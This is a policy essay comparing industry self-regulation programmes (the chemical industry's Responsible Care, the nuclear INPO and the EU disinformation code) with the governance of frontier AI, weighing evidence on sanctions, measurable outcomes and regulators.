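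### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish between companies. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The programme consisted of ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

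The programme required companies to carry out certain activities but set no pollution targets. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Each company chose its own targets, much as AI developers choose their own thresholds, and assessed its own progress in a yearly report signed by its chief executive. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel members but had never done so.

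King and Lenox could test the programme because US law makes factories report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they belong to the association. They studied 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, about a third of which belonged to members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry:

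*relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions*

Companies whose plants were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care, and after joining they improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler calculations they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. Their study is therefore better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

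Over the same period, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Anyone who looked only at the members' totals would have concluded that the code had worked. The American Chemistry Council still reports its results this way. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) gives a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, based on members' data alone.

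A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. It examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. One of its methods used conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether the company would join. For example, if Dow Chemical joined because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, that pressure would not directly change how much its Louisiana plant polluted, so a difference in pollution there would more likely be an effect of membership.

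Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline. The exact figure deserves some caution, because an earlier draft with fewer plants, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, reported increases of 7–9% in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some of its calculations. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

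Free riding is the most likely explanation. A company that pollutes keeps the savings, while the whole industry's reputation suffers. A member of Responsible Care could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for cleaner equipment, and King and Lenox describe membership as a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless companies look alike. After an accident, a company could cite its membership as evidence that it had not been negligent. The association had little power over such members because they faced no real threat of expulsion.

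The record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant reduction between 1995 and 2010, so any benefit may have been limited to the early years. They suggest that safety is in every company's interest. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours, so a code without sanctions would be expected to do more about explosions.

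### Whether outside certification helped

The association's members were not very open with the public either. In 1992 the campaign group Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 facilities in the programme and asked nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58% responded, and only 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other companies in the industry. When the campaigners repeated their test two years later, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

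In 2002 the association decided to require independent certification. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the association answered criticism from Lenox that year by pointing to its new management system and to outside checks on its members' security. Certification for the whole programme began in 2005. Accredited auditing firms visited headquarters and plants, and every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

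Later evidence does not support such a favourable verdict. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other chemical plants before and after certification began, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results give no sign of a large benefit, though a small one remains possible.

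The auditors were checking the wrong thing if the aim was to reduce pollution. An earlier draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), explains that the standard required a company to have a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals but did not say how ambitious the goals had to be, so a plant with modest goals could pass. The auditors in the White House accord have much the same task.

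Certification may still be worthwhile, for two reasons. By 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so auditors may have had little left to improve. Vidovic and colleagues also cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the chemical industry modelled its certification. Both found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than others did.

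### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO inspects its members' plants but keeps its findings from the public. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of how nuclear safety changed after the accident, Joseph Rees judged this form of self-regulation surprisingly successful.

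The book's title comes from a speech by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". He meant that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) adds that utilities had little to gain from taking risks, because the government regulated their revenues. A utility that cut corners could not use the savings to take over the market.

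An INPO inspection puts pressure on a utility. The inspectors include experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who know where to look for problems. They report to the chief executive, give the plant a numerical grade and follow up on what they find. In slides for a talk at Stanford, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists other reasons it works, including the annual conference of chief executives, pressure from the rest of the industry and insurance rates. An executive whose plant has a poor grade has to face colleagues whose companies the plant also puts at risk.

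Financial liability adds to this pressure. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners share the cost of a severe accident at any one plant. Jack Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the official regulator, argues that this made the plants insurers of one another. If, as he writes in *Why is INPO far more effective than*, a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, membership is effectively mandatory.

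A utility that resisted all of this still faced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants and can shut them down. Rees described it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO could keep most of its findings confidential and still have a credible threat, because utilities knew it might later disclose them.

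Performance improved a great deal. Taylor and Wolak measure it by the capacity factor, a plant's output as a share of what it could produce by running at full power all year. For a 50-megawatt unit that produced 328,500 megawatt-hours, this is

*328,500 ÷ (50 × 8,760) = 0.75*

or 75%. The average for US reactors rose from less than 50% in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. This is mainly a measure of reliability, although a plant that seldom has to shut down unexpectedly is probably also better run. Taylor and Wolak also note that the country had no major nuclear accident in the decades after Three Mile Island.

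The absence of accidents proves less than it seems to. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a watchdog group, quotes an official estimate that the chance of another severe accident within 20 years was about 50%. Even if the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of getting through 30 years without one would have been

*0.5^(30/20) ≈ 35%*

The improvement is also hard to attribute to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that almost every company in a concentrated industry typically joins such a programme at the same time, which leaves no non-members to compare the members with. The case for INPO therefore rests on Rees's account of how it worked and on a long improvement in reliability. Nobody has measured INPO's effect the way others have measured the effect of Responsible Care.

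POGO also casts doubt on how much the industry feared the regulator. It quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If he was right, pressure from other utilities and insurers must have mattered more than the threat of regulation.

Even with these doubts, INPO is the best evidence that an industry can keep safety reports from the public and still become safer. But the public depended less on INPO's reports than it does on AI companies' accounts of their models. Anyone could see how much electricity a plant produced and whether it had shut down, and the NRC had its own inspectors. INPO's reports also went to people with a strong interest in acting on them. A Model Report under the EU code goes to a small regulator, and competitors who might suffer from another company's accident never see it.

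### The EU's disinformation code

The code of practice on disinformation is the one most closely related to the EU code for AI, because the European Commission promoted both, and Google and Microsoft have signed both. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the first version in October 2018, together with several advertising associations. They promised, among other things, to make political advertising more transparent, act against fake accounts and help researchers study disinformation.

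The platforms reported on their own progress and largely decided what to include. The Commission's September 2020 assessment found that the code lacked indicators of whether the platforms' policies worked, as well as shared definitions and precise commitments. A platform could report, for example, that it had removed millions of fake accounts without giving readers any way to tell how many remained. Researchers also lacked the data for an independent evaluation. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2021 that the code had fallen short of its goal of holding the platforms accountable.

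A stronger version of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. It required figures for individual member states, and the largest platforms had to report every six months in a common format, which made gaps easier to see. When the first reports appeared in February 2023, the Commission criticised Twitter's for providing too little data and no information on its commitments to fact-checkers. Twitter left the code that May, and the code gave the Commission no way to keep it in or to punish it for leaving.

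The Commission's power came from the Digital Services Act, a law that has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 whether or not they sign the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the Act, partly for keeping an inadequate register of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data, both of which the code also covers.

In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators recognised the code as a code of conduct under the Act, with effect from July. It is now a benchmark for judging whether a platform deals properly with disinformation, and a signatory's yearly independent audit covers its commitments under the code. But signing is still voluntary, and a platform can choose which commitments to accept. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not take on the commitments on fact-checking. SB 53 gives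 AI developers a similar incentive to promise less once a promise has legal weight.

Nobody can say with much confidence whether the code has reduced disinformation, because there is no agreed measure of how much exists and no equivalent of the data on toxic releases that chemical companies must report. Official assessors could judge how well platforms reported, but could hardly judge what their efforts achieved.

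### Which conditions frontier AI meets

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Disinformation code | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions for poor performers | Expulsion, never used in the years studied | Pressure from other utilities, insurance and the NRC | None in the code itself; fines under the law since 2023 | EU fines since August 2026; small fines in California; none in the White House accord |
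| Measurable outcomes | Yes, but the code set no targets | Output, shutdowns and accidents | No agreed measure | Very few |
| Shared interest in avoiding any member's accident | Moderate | Very strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Regulator able to step in | Yes, but separate from the code | Yes | Since 2023 | In the EU since August 2026 |

Sanctions matter mainly because some companies would otherwise free ride. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, notes that most companies may comply voluntarily only if the code is forced on the minority. King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" should administer the sanctions, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. The European Commission could do this for AI in the EU.

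Frontier AI does worst on measurable outcomes. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because a law had required every large plant to report the same quantities for years. AI companies' test results can't be compared in this way. Compulsory public reporting of incidents would help, but there are too few developers for the statistical comparison that thousands of chemical plants made possible.

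A number can also mislead if it measures the wrong danger. The oil company BP claimed its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 more. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* blames BP for focusing on workers' everyday injuries and neglecting the processes that prevent major accidents. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting how often its model refuses dangerous requests but not monitoring closely enough what its AI agents do inside the company.

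AI developers, like nuclear utilities, can to some extent suffer for one another's failures. Australia's planned law, for example, responds to a breach by OpenAI but would cover every developer. Nuclear utilities, however, had reason to fear that one accident would close them all, because a country can replace nuclear power with other sources of electricity. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banks, which people regard as too essential to shut down, and which therefore had less reason to restrain one another before the 2008 financial crisis. AI is probably closer to banking in this respect, especially now that governments want their own countries' companies to lead.

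AI developers also face more competition than nuclear utilities did. A utility could teach another how to run a reactor safely without losing customers, but an AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks. Nor do AI developers share the cost of one another's accidents, as reactor owners do. If each had to pay part of the damage caused by any other's model, it would have a financial reason to demand inspections of its competitors.

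Europe now has an AI regulator that can step in, but the AI Office has 140 employees, compared with about 4,000 at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI models, unlike reactors, also don't need a licence before they can operate. Reactors change slowly, so inspectors see much the same machine each year, while an AI company might replace its main model several times between annual inspections.
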